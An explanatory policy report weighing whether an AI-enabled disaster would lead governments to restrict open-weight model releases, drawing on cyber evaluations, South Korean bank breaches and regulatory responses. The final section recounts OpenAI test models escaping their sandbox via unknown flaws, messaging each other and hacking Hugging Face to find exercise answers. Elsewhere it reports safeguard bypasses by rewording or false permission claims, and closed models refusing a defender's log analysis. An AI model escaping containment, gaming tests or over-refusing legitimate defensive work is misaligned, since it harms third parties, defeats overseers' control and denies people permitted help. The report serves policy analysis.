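# Whether a disaster traced to an open-weight AI model would mainly restrict open release

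## What is an open-weight model, and how could a government respond to a disaster?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, often hundreds of billions of them, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own service or a partner's. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed, while Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is open-weight.

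If attackers used a downloaded model to cause a disaster, such as shutting down a country's hospitals or payment system or killing people, governments could restrict the publication, export, import or use of open-weight models. They could instead put obligations on every company that builds the most capable AI, open or closed, or leave developers alone and go after the attackers. Nobody has traced a disaster of that size to an open-weight model, and the closest cases, such as the attacks on South Korean banks in 2026, were much smaller. We therefore have to forecast which response is likelier from small incidents, existing law and the history of other tools that can be copied.

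### What changes when a developer publishes weights

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data required by the standard definition of open source AI. People who download the weights could not rebuild the model from scratch, and many could not run it at home either. Moonshot puts its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the "3-trillion-parameter class", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, that is about 1,500 gigabytes, which no ordinary computer can load. Users without their own servers have to rent such a model from a hosting platform, meaning a site or cloud service that stores weights for download or runs models for customers. A government could therefore regulate hosting platforms as well as developers.

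Open release, the publishing of a model's weights for download, is a separate policy problem because the developer cannot recall the copies afterwards. The developer also cannot monitor users or cut them off, since the model runs on machines the developer does not control. Users can remove the safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, makes the same points. It calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" where a model has dangerous abilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well one Chinese model resisted prompts meant to trick it. CAISI noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards,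 however well it scores on such a test.

A closed developer can cut off access to its model after release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes this from inside the company. Anthropic could have cut off the defenders if they had misused the model. A company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them, so it must decide before release whether to give people access. When the Chinese developer Z.ai found that its GLM-5.3 was very good at exploiting security flaws, it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model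 is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A law passed after a disaster could not take back the model that the attackers used. It could apply to future releases and to the people who host and run copies of the model, if those people are within the government's jurisdiction and have not hidden their copies.

Users value this same openness. According to AISI, an organisation can run an open-weight model privately without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a narrow task, pay only for the computing, and rely on a version that no supplier can alter or withdraw. Some safety research also needs the weights. A restriction would hurt the people who use open models for these purposes, most of whom have nothing to do with hacking.

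### Who makes the leading open models, and how far behind they are

The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The main publishers are Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The best American one is Ergo, whose weights Amazon released on December 1, 2026.

A common measure of how far an open model trails closed ones is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same test score. By that method, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Ergo 177 days behind on December 3. A model's lag grows every day until a better model replaces it, so Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out. The method does not count models that laboratories keep for themselves.

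Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives an average lag of four months in general ability for the first part of 2026. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The gap is probably partly because some open models were trained for the public tests, which would mean the shorter figures understate the lag.

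The risk of a disaster depends less on a model's general ability than on its ability at something dangerous, and the published government tests deal mostly with hacking. In July, AISI estimated that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate rests on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish, it got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It sees the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix vulnerabilities that attackers will soon be able to find.

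Later that month AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's model of July 2026, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the first exercise, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choice on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The second exercise, called "The Last Ones", was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2 had reached 11.

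Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, took these numbers as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. The gap is wide, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it a way in. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. A criminal with an ordinary account would face those safeguards, so the gap in usefulness to a criminal may be smaller than 17 steps against 28.5. However, real networks often have active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, and the simulated network had neither.

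Newer models have surpassed those figures. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about a month after Kimi K3's, and Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the firm's best result for an open model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

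Moonshot later released Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new ranges with stronger defences than the older ones, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training. Neither model finished the hardest range. AISI judges that the gap between open and closed models "has broadly held" while the level of ability that anyone can download has risen. That rise matters more for the risk of a disaster, because even with a constant five-month lag, the public can download each generation of closed models' hacking ability within half a year.

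It is unclear how far this applies to other kinds of disaster. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but this does not show that its answers would help somebody make a weapon.

### The possible responses

After a disaster, a government could choose from at least seven kinds of measure, which differ mainly in whom they bind. The Chinese export rule in the table is a real draft, and the other examples are invented to illustrate each kind.

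| Response | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release restriction | Developers who want to publish weights | A law forbids publishing any model that can break into a test network unaided, unless a state laboratory clears it first |
| Export control by the country of origin | Developers in that country | China's draft of October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware |
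| Use restriction by an importing country | Companies and public bodies that run the models | A financial regulator forbids banks to run models from a named country |
| Duty on hosting platforms | Download sites and cloud services | A government orders platforms to take down a named model and to check the identity of customers who rent similar ones |
| Frontier-wide obligation | Every developer at or near the highest capability of the day | All such developers must report serious incidents within three days, whether or not they publish weights |
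| Security duty | The organisations that attackers target | Hospitals and banks must install urgent software fixes within two days |
| Prosecution alone | The attackers | Police arrest the hackers and seize their servers, and the law stays as it was |

Which of these responses a government can use depends on where the model comes from. It can control the export of its own companies' weights, but not weights that a foreign company has already put online. For those, it has to act on its own users and platforms or try to influence the foreign government. China's draft, still open for public comment when ChinaTechNews.com described it, is an example of the country of origin acting first.

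Advocates of the responses in the last two rows of the table would say that the others come too late. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on improving security in public and private systems. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Getting fixes to users faster would help against such attacks, while stopping the next open release would not.

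Prosecution has a mixed record. Uren describes an international police operation that in June 2026 took down 106 servers and domains behind one criminal network, but he notes that some services disrupted in earlier rounds were back within months. Still, police already have the powers they need on the day of the attack, while most other measures need a new rule or at least a new order.

### What would count as "mainly" restricting open release

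Governments rarely choose a single measure, so the question needs a test that can be checked against what they do. A response mainly restricts open release if its first binding measures apply to publishing, hosting or using downloadable weights and do not affect developers of closed models.

A measure is "binding" if somebody can be punished for ignoring it, so speeches, drafts and voluntary pledges do not qualify. "First" matters because a regulator can issue an order in days, while a general law on AI can take years. If a country banned a model in the first month and regulated the whole industry three years later, its response would still count by this test as mainly restricting open release. A narrow restriction would also count, such as a rule against running one Chinese company's weights, even if American weights remained available to download.

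A rule can also apply to all developers on paper but affect only some of them in practice. Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model on demand. A closed developer can comply by switching off its service, but a developer that publishes weights cannot comply, so for them the law would amount to a ban. Under the test, this still counts as a frontier-wide obligation because closed developers also have a real duty. If the disaster leads only to security duties or prosecutions, the answer is no, because neither open release nor closed developers have been restricted.

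### Marginal risk

The public argument will be about whether restricting open release is justified, which is a separate question from whether a restriction would happen. That argument usually centers on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what attackers could do with closed models or other available tools. If a gang could have carried out the same attack with a closed model or ordinary hacking software, the open model's marginal risk in that case was close to zero, even though the gang used it.

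Defenders of open release rely on this comparison, and a case described by Uren supports them. One hacker in Addis Ababa, with little evident skill, used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and carried on. If safeguards on closed models stop so little, an open model's lack of them adds little risk. Uren concludes more narrowly that a model cannot tell a criminal from a hired tester without knowing who is asking and why.

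People who favour restrictions make the same comparison and reach a different conclusion. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. (Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that finding.) Attacks using open models can also cost less. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model also got less far. The developer of a closed model can at least close the account of a hacker it discovers among its customers.

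Much of the disagreement is about what to compare an open model with. A strong open model adds a lot of risk compared with a closed model whose safeguards work. It adds less if a user can get past the closed model's safeguards by lying persistently, and it may add very little compared with earlier open models, which nobody can recall. If each release is compared only with the one before, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Defenders of open release will want to judge each model by the risk it adds, while supporters of restrictions will want to judge the whole series.

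After a disaster, investigators might learn fairly soon which model the attackers used if they obtained a copy of the attackers' working files, as researchers did in the case of the hacker in Addis Ababa. It would be much harder to establish what the attackers would have managed without that model, and a government under pressure to act within weeks would probably have to decide how to respond before anyone knew.

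## What happened after hackers used open-weight models on South Korean banks?

In October 2026, South Korean regulators were responding to an intruder who had used AI to break into a string of financial firms. They were already giving orders when the names of the models became public. The case is the closest so far to a disaster caused with an open-weight model, although the intruder stole data and nobody died.

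### The breaches

The break-ins became public on September 30, as Smalley reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). The next day, Shinhan Bank announced that the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers had leaked. KB Kookmin Bank then reported 119 affected customers, and Hana Bank reported 89. Coker reported in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) that a smaller lender, Yegaram Savings Bank, lost the data of about 40,000 people.

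The count of affected firms and people kept rising as firms checked their systems. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) put it at seven firms and more than 67,000 people on October 5. On October 14 the Financial Services Commission, which regulates the industry, reported 16 firms and about 100,000 records. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) lists four banks, four savings banks, consumer lenders, online investment firms and cryptocurrency businesses among the victims. Shinhan and Yegaram account for roughly two thirds of the records.

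Some of the stolen records contained resident registration numbers, which are South Korea's national identity numbers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), early press reports also mentioned stolen card information and, in some cases, outages. The commission later said it had found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked. Its account is probably more reliable on this point, since it was collecting reports from the firms.

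On October 14 the commission was still investigating whether the same group had carried out all 16 breaches, and CrowdStrike, the security firm that traced the attacks, called the number of victims unconfirmed. The totals may therefore include break-ins that nobody has shown involved an open-weight model.

Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reports that the intruder breached several of the firms through supporting systems that employees or loan brokers use, such as a service where brokers check the progress of a loan application. The intruder did not need to get into the banks' core systems.

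In the days after the breaches, demand deposits at the five largest banks fell from 675.5 trillion won on September 30 to 655.4 trillion on October 11, as Park reports in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026). The drop was about 3%, or $15 billion. Fixed-term deposits fell by another 2.7 trillion won after rising for five months. Demand deposits also change for ordinary reasons such as payrolls and tax bills, so the breaches may not explain the whole fall. Even so, the banks may have lost far more in deposits than one would expect from the number of victims, given that the hackers stole data and left balances untouched.

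### What the police and CrowdStrike found

Police opened a formal investigation on October 6 with a team of 28. They soon linked 28 internet addresses to the attacks, but the intruder had used most of them to hide the real source, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). The financial authorities counted 33 addresses in at least 12 countries. Police cautioned that an address alone could not show where an attacker was, because people can route their traffic through other places.

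CrowdStrike got further because the intruder carelessly left folders on two servers open to anyone. Its report, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), came out on October 7. The firm had traced the attacks to the first server, and the folders there led it to the second, in Hong Kong. Together, the folders held the hacking software's settings and the saved histories of the intruder's sessions with AI tools.

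In one session the intruder asked for help writing a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher living in Guangdong province in southern China. CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker, but the same person had earlier entered a birth date in 2007, which would make them 19. The firm had only "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. Reuters reported in *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (Claims Journal, 2026) that it called a phone number from CrowdStrike's report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking.

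As of October 8, the South Korean authorities had not identified anyone, according to Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026). Later that month, police announced a success in a different case. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) describes seven suspects who allegedly stole 8.2 million pieces of personal information from more than 90 organisations over about a year. They had used AI tools to hack 60 targets and demanded a total of 360 million won from 38 of the victims. The alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old who had learned to hack while working at a security company, was already in detention.

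That ring took far more data than the bank intruder did, and the Seoul police dealt with it by ordinary means. The bank case was harder because the most likely suspect was in another country and known only from an unreliable résumé.

### Which models the intruder used

The hackers did most of the hacking with ARTEX, a program for finding weaknesses in networks. A Chinese security engineer had published it in 2026. ARTEX is an agent, meaning software that has an AI model carry out a task step by step. It contains no model, so users connect it to one they choose, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Its web page included an instruction not to try it on real online systems.

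The intruder connected it to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, according to Coker's summary of CrowdStrike's findings. The intruder also ran sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for having a model write and run software. CrowdStrike found that two models from other companies, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 and the closed Grok 4.6, had supplied "additional Claude Code sessions".

So the intruder used Claude Code at least partly to run models that Anthropic did not make. It is less clear whether the intruder also used Anthropic's own models. Several news reports say that the intruder "asked Claude" where people sell stolen Korean data, and had Claude write the résumé. Those reporters may have meant Anthropic's model, or used the program's name for whatever model was running inside it. Bot Mutiny points out that the published findings do not identify the model used in the remaining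 sessions. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters.

The answer would not change much about the break-ins because, by Coker's account, the intruder found and exploited the victims' weaknesses mainly with ARTEX, and so mainly with DeepSeek. The requests that reporters attribute to Claude concern the intruder's later search for buyers. It is therefore reasonable to call this an attack with open-weight models, though the intruder also used at least one closed model.

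CrowdStrike thought it likely that the intruder used DeepSeek's model through a reseller, a business that sells the use of other companies' models, so the intruder probably did not download the weights. If the reseller passed requests on to DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have cut off the account, had it noticed, just as a closed developer could. If the reseller ran its own copy, only the reseller could have stepped in. The published findings do not show which it was. In either case, a company could have cut off the intruder's access, whereas the main worry about open release is a model running on a criminal's own machines, where nobody else can switch it off.

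The intruder may have chosen DeepSeek because of its price, even though Grok was available. In AISI's tests, a long attack attempt with a different DeepSeek model cost about a seventieth as much as one with Claude. At that price, an attacker can run a weaker model against many more targets.

### South Korea's response

The measures below are the main ones officials took or discussed in the first half of October. Only some had taken effect by mid-October.

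| Measure | Status by mid-October 2026 | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Check all systems reachable from the internet, and the controls on who can log in | Regulators had instructed firms to do it by October 5 | Financial firms |
| Police investigation | Opened October 6 | The attackers |
| Inspection of 555 firms in 12 areas of security | Results published October 14 | Financial firms |
| Questioning of five bank heads in parliament | Committee approved the summons for October 19 | Banks' chief executives |
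| Greater accountability of chief executives and boards for security | Planned | Financial firms |
| Looser rules on separating banks' networks | Under consideration | Financial firms, which would gain more freedom |

South Korea responded with security duties and a criminal investigation. None of these measures applies to AI developers, hosting platforms or people who want to run a model. By the test set out earlier, which looks at the first binding measures, South Korea neither mainly restricted open release nor put obligations on frontier developers.

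The inspections found deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms. Firms had not installed security updates, had lost track of old systems that the manufacturer no longer supported, or had nobody watching for intrusions at night. The commission's secretary general, Shin Jin-chang, called this "deeply troubling" because regulators had repeatedly warned firms, including after a large breach at the card company Lotte Card in 2025. In response, the commission plans to hold chief executives and boards more accountable.

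Members of parliament also focused on the banks. Park Sang-hyuk, the committee's secretary and a member of the ruling party, said they would question the bank heads about their responsibility for the lapses and ask them to commit to spending more on security. Most of the large banks had begun promising to do so by October 11. KB Kookmin, for example, plans to raise its security budget from 86.1 billion won to more than 100 billion.

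The only proposal that directly concerned the use of AI would make it easier for banks to use. South Korean network-separation rules keep banks' internal systems apart from outside networks, which makes it hard for them to use AI services that run elsewhere. The commission's chairman told parliament on October 8 that the government was considering relaxing those rules, because defenders had "no choice but to use AI" against attackers who had it. Officials had been discussing the change since June, so the attacks gave them another argument for something they already wanted to do. Governments often respond to a crisis with a plan they already have, and those plans differ from country to country.

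In the remarks that Smalley quotes, President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people without special skills hack with ease, and he promised staff and money to limit the damage. He did not single out Chinese or downloadable models, although officials had already said publicly that they suspected a Chinese tool. They did not yet have CrowdStrike's list of models, which came out a day later. A government can order banks to fix their login systems without knowing which model was used, but it needs the model's name to ban it, so a ban will tend to come later even where officials want one.

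The only person known to have restricted an open release was ARTEX's developer, who goes by Autumn-27. By two days after CrowdStrike's report, the developer had closed the project, complaining that "some bad actors" had abused it, and said there would be no more public versions. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that Reuters found the project's page gone from GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Closing the project stopped the developer's improvements but took away hardly anything that attackers already had, because people who had downloaded ARTEX kept their copies and modified versions in English and Korean remained available. ARTEX is a program, not a set of weights, but copies of weights would also remain in circulation after a developer withdrew them.

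### Tying an attack to one model

Investigators trying to identify the model an attacker used can look in three places: the victim's systems, the records of whoever ran the model, and the attacker's own files. In the Korean case, only the attacker's files revealed which model it was.

The victims' systems and the attacking servers can reveal which hacking software was used. Before CrowdStrike published anything, South Korea's Yonhap news agency reported that one attacking server displayed a Chinese phrase associated with ARTEX. But ARTEX works with many models, so the phrase could not show which one the hackers had connected to it. A break-in directed by DeepSeek and one directed by ChatGPT might look much the same to the bank.

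Closed developers and platforms that rent out open-weight models may both have account details, payment records and logs of what each customer asked. Korean police could in principle ask the reseller for its records, although a reseller in another country might refuse or might not have kept any. An attacker who runs the weights on their own machine creates no such records anywhere else, so investigators have to obtain the machine or find a copy of what was on it.

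Investigators have been lucky so far in identifying the models hackers used. CrowdStrike found folders that the intruder had left open. Security researchers at OALABS received a copy of the Addis Ababa hacker's working files from a machine he had broken into and was using for further attacks. He had also edited his résumé there, which gave his full name and a link to his LinkedIn profile. We know which models these two people used because neither took basic precautions. If a careful group ran an open-weight model on its own hardware and wiped the disks afterwards, it would be much harder to tell which model it had used, so such groups are probably missing from the public cases. But a disaster would bring in intelligence services, which can get into machines that a security company cannot.

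Even good files leave some doubt about which model an attacker used. A settings file records the name of the model the attacker asked for, but a reseller could supply a cheaper model under that name. Anyone can also modify an open-weight model and publish the result under a new name. If investigators have the weights, they can compare them with those of known models. With only the conversations, they must judge from the style and ability of the answers, which is unreliable, partly because developers often train one model on another's outputs. This practice, called distillation, makes models resemble each other.

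Anyone drafting a ban would face the same problem. If a government banned a model by name after an attack, people could rename a modified copy within a day, and officials would have to argue about whether the ban covered it.

The mixture of tools used against the Korean banks also makes it hard to say what to blame. The intruder used a Chinese hacking program called ARTEX, two Chinese open-weight models, a closed American model and an American coding program. Reuters began its story with ARTEX and Claude Code, and named DeepSeek only as a model that ARTEX can use. Korean officials talked about ARTEX. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) gave DeepSeek as the main model. These accounts are all consistent with CrowdStrike's findings, but a reader of one might want to restrict Chinese weights, while a reader of another might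 want new duties for Anthropic. After a disaster involving a similar mixture, officials would have some freedom to emphasise whichever part suited their preferred policy.

### Could the intruder have done it with closed models?

Adam Meyers, who runs the CrowdStrike team that investigated the attacks, told Moon that AI had enabled this fairly unskilled attacker to do "all of it." The tools did work that had previously required specialist knowledge. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has some interest in making them sound formidable, but Meyers also said the attacks succeeded because the affected systems had so little security.

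The judgement, if we accept it, shows how much the intruder gained from AI in general. The marginal risk of open release may still have been small, because the hacker in Addis Ababa used late-2025 closed models to get into at least 14 companies. According to the OALABS report that Uren quotes, he often gave "vague, low-skill prompts", and Claude worked out the technical steps for him. The intruder in the Korean case was about as unskilled and got into a similar number of firms, using models that came out later.

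Uren thinks the substitution also works in the other direction. He argues that by June 2026 the Addis Ababa hacker could have automated his attacks just as far with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a user's own computer. Nobody appears to have tested this by repeating the intrusions, but the Korean attacks a few months later make it easier to believe. Both kinds of model therefore seem good enough for routine break-ins at poorly defended companies. Taking away open-weight models would push such hackers towards closed ones, where they would have to lie about having permission.

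This comparison has two limits. First, the models that the Addis Ababa hacker fooled are about a year old, and their successors may be harder to fool. If most closed models now resist simple tricks as well as Claude did in Anthropic's tests, an unskilled hacker in late 2026 would gain more from an open model than the comparison implies. Second, although the Korean intruder used Grok 4.6, the published findings do not show whether it helped with the break-ins or ever refused a request.

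The other reason is that these were easy targets. An attack that could shut down a payment system would have to get through better defences, where the strongest models matter more. Uren himself wrote in June that open-weight models could not yet run fully automated campaigns on request and mainly sped up the work of experts. These two attacks therefore don't show how much an open model would add to a more difficult one.

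### How far the Korean case generalises

The main reason for caution is that the harm was limited. The leaked phone numbers and loan limits expose people to fraud, and the commission warned the public about phishing and loan scams, but the banks kept operating. Regulators could treat the episode as a failure of bank security that happened to involve AI. That view would be much harder to hold if hospitals had lost their computer systems and patients had died. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) quotes experts who thought larger attacks were possible.

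The victims were also easy to blame because they had ignored warnings. This may be true in other countries too. Inspectors who visit several hundred organisations will nearly always find missing updates and weak logins, and they would look harder after a disaster. Some version of the Korean security measures is therefore likely to follow almost any large AI-assisted attack. The case doesn't show whether a government under more pressure would go further.

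The response was fast largely because the Financial Services Commission already regulates banks and could give them orders on the first day. It has no comparable authority over DeepSeek. After an attack on hospitals or power stations, the first orders would probably come from those industries' regulators and again apply to the organisations attacked. Rules for AI models would have to come from other parts of government, and in many countries from new laws. A few weeks in October are too short a period to rule out such rules, in South Korea or elsewhere.

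Finally, South Korea had little to gain from restricting the models. The developers of DeepSeek and GLM are in China, and the suspected attacker may be too. If Seoul had forbidden South Koreans to run DeepSeek, the intruder could have kept using it, while Korean companies that used it lawfully would have lost it. Such a ban was still possible, since governments sometimes respond to an event with measures that would not have prevented it. But China's government had direct authority over both developers, and it proposed its export ban on AI technology for generating malware in the same month.

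## Why did an accident with closed models start a fight over open ones?

In July 2026, about two months before the Korean breaches became public, American officials and companies were arguing over whether to restrict open-weight models. But the accident getting the most attention involved closed models from OpenAI, which had escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download.

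### The events by date

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 9–13 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose models did it. Moonshot launches Kimi K3 and promises to publish its weights on July 27 |
| July 20 | Axios reports that the Trump administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
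| July 24 | Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations publish a letter defending open weights |
| July 25–26 | OpenAI and Google sign the letter |
| July 27 | Nvidia launches the Open Secure AI Alliance, Anthropic's chief executive publishes a statement, and Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights |

OpenAI had weakened its models' safeguards to test their full ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company never planned to release. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the software that fetched code packages for them. Models working on separate exercises also used that software to leave each other messages about what they had learned.

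No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and the models stuck on these searched other companies' computers for answers. They found Hugging Face login keys exposed online, combined them with other previously unknown flaws, and ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no tampering with the public models on its site. Most of the intruding models already had the right answers by then, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

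### Kimi K3 or the hack?

Journalists disagreed about what started the dispute. Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) presented the companies' campaign as a result of the hack. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) named Kimi K3 as the trigger.

The dates suggest that Kimi's rise, rather than the accident, started the fight. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the report that alarmed the industry, said that Kimi's rise was reviving earlier efforts to keep Chinese models out. It appeared the day before OpenAI's admission, and at that point even Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker had used a closed model or an open one. Officials had considered several measures against Chinese models in 2025, but colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had blocked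 them all. Some of those colleagues had since left.

Kimi K3 also gave officials and companies reasons to worry unrelated to hacking. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers in a blind test preferred it to every leading American model for one kind of web programming, and Moonshot priced it well below the top American models. American officials soon accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which they called theft.

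The launch would probably have caused a dispute by itself, while the hack alone would more likely have led to questions about how OpenAI tests its models. The hack may still have helped to start the dispute, since Axios's sources also mentioned fresh fears about cybersecurity and Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion four days earlier. Its clearer effect was to add security to a quarrel about trade and China, and both sides used it in their arguments.

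### From closed models to open ones

People worried about open release argued that anyone would soon be able to download a model capable of the same hack. Perrigo estimated that open models were three to six months behind the closed ones that carried out the attack. If that was right, by winter a criminal could have a model capable of breaking into a technology company. OpenAI also wrote in August that open-source models, among others, "will soon reach comparable capabilities".

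Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could stop the test runs and restrict access to the research model. Moonshot could not do the same with downloaded copies of Kimi. The person running a copy could switch it off, but an attacker would not want to, and a careless user might not notice the problem in time. Even OpenAI's security staff took until July 19 to investigate, ten days after the attack on outside companies began.

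OpenAI also found that its models were far less likely to attack computer systems during the exercises when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, and the drop could be more than a hundredfold. People who download weights choose their own instructions and software, so they may leave out such protections.

The forecast has some weak points. The lag of three to six months is measured against closed models that the public can use, but the model mainly responsible was an unreleased prototype, so the real delay could be longer. The models also did an enormous amount of reasoning during the attack, and few criminals could pay for that much. On July 23, during the dispute, AISI and CAISI published the tests in which Kimi K3 fell well short of the best American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a closed model from June, but that doesn't show that an open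 model could yet do what OpenAI's prototype did.

Supporters of open release could point out that the accident happened inside a closed laboratory. OpenAI already ran software that monitored the reasoning of many of its models, but it had not turned this on for the test. It later estimated that the improved version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. A closed developer's control over its model helps only if the developer uses it, and outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

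### The closed models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack by giving leading closed models the attacker's real commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so no stolen passwords left its systems during the analysis. Using that model, it analyzed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days.

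Hugging Face did not name the closed models at first. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The campaign's best anecdote thus involved Anthropic, which would soon be the main holdout from the industry's letter.

Perrigo wrote that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only because of the Chinese model, but Hugging Face's own account is that its monitoring system had already raised the alarm and that it used the model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the logs. The company also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in an interview, arguing that open source is the fastest way to give every defender the abilities that attackers already have (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese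 AI model*). Hugging Face's business depends on open models. In the same article, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, concluded that the safeguards on American models had hurt American defenders.

The case is strong evidence against forbidding American companies to run Chinese weights, because such a rule would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 during an attack. It is weaker evidence against restricting future releases of the most dangerous models, because GLM-5.2 was already public and reading an attacker's logs takes less skill than carrying out the attack. Thomas Wolf, another Hugging Face co-founder, would probably reply that defenders will not be able to rely on less capable models for long. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he thinks defenders facing a frontier model need tools close to the frontier within hours or even minutes.

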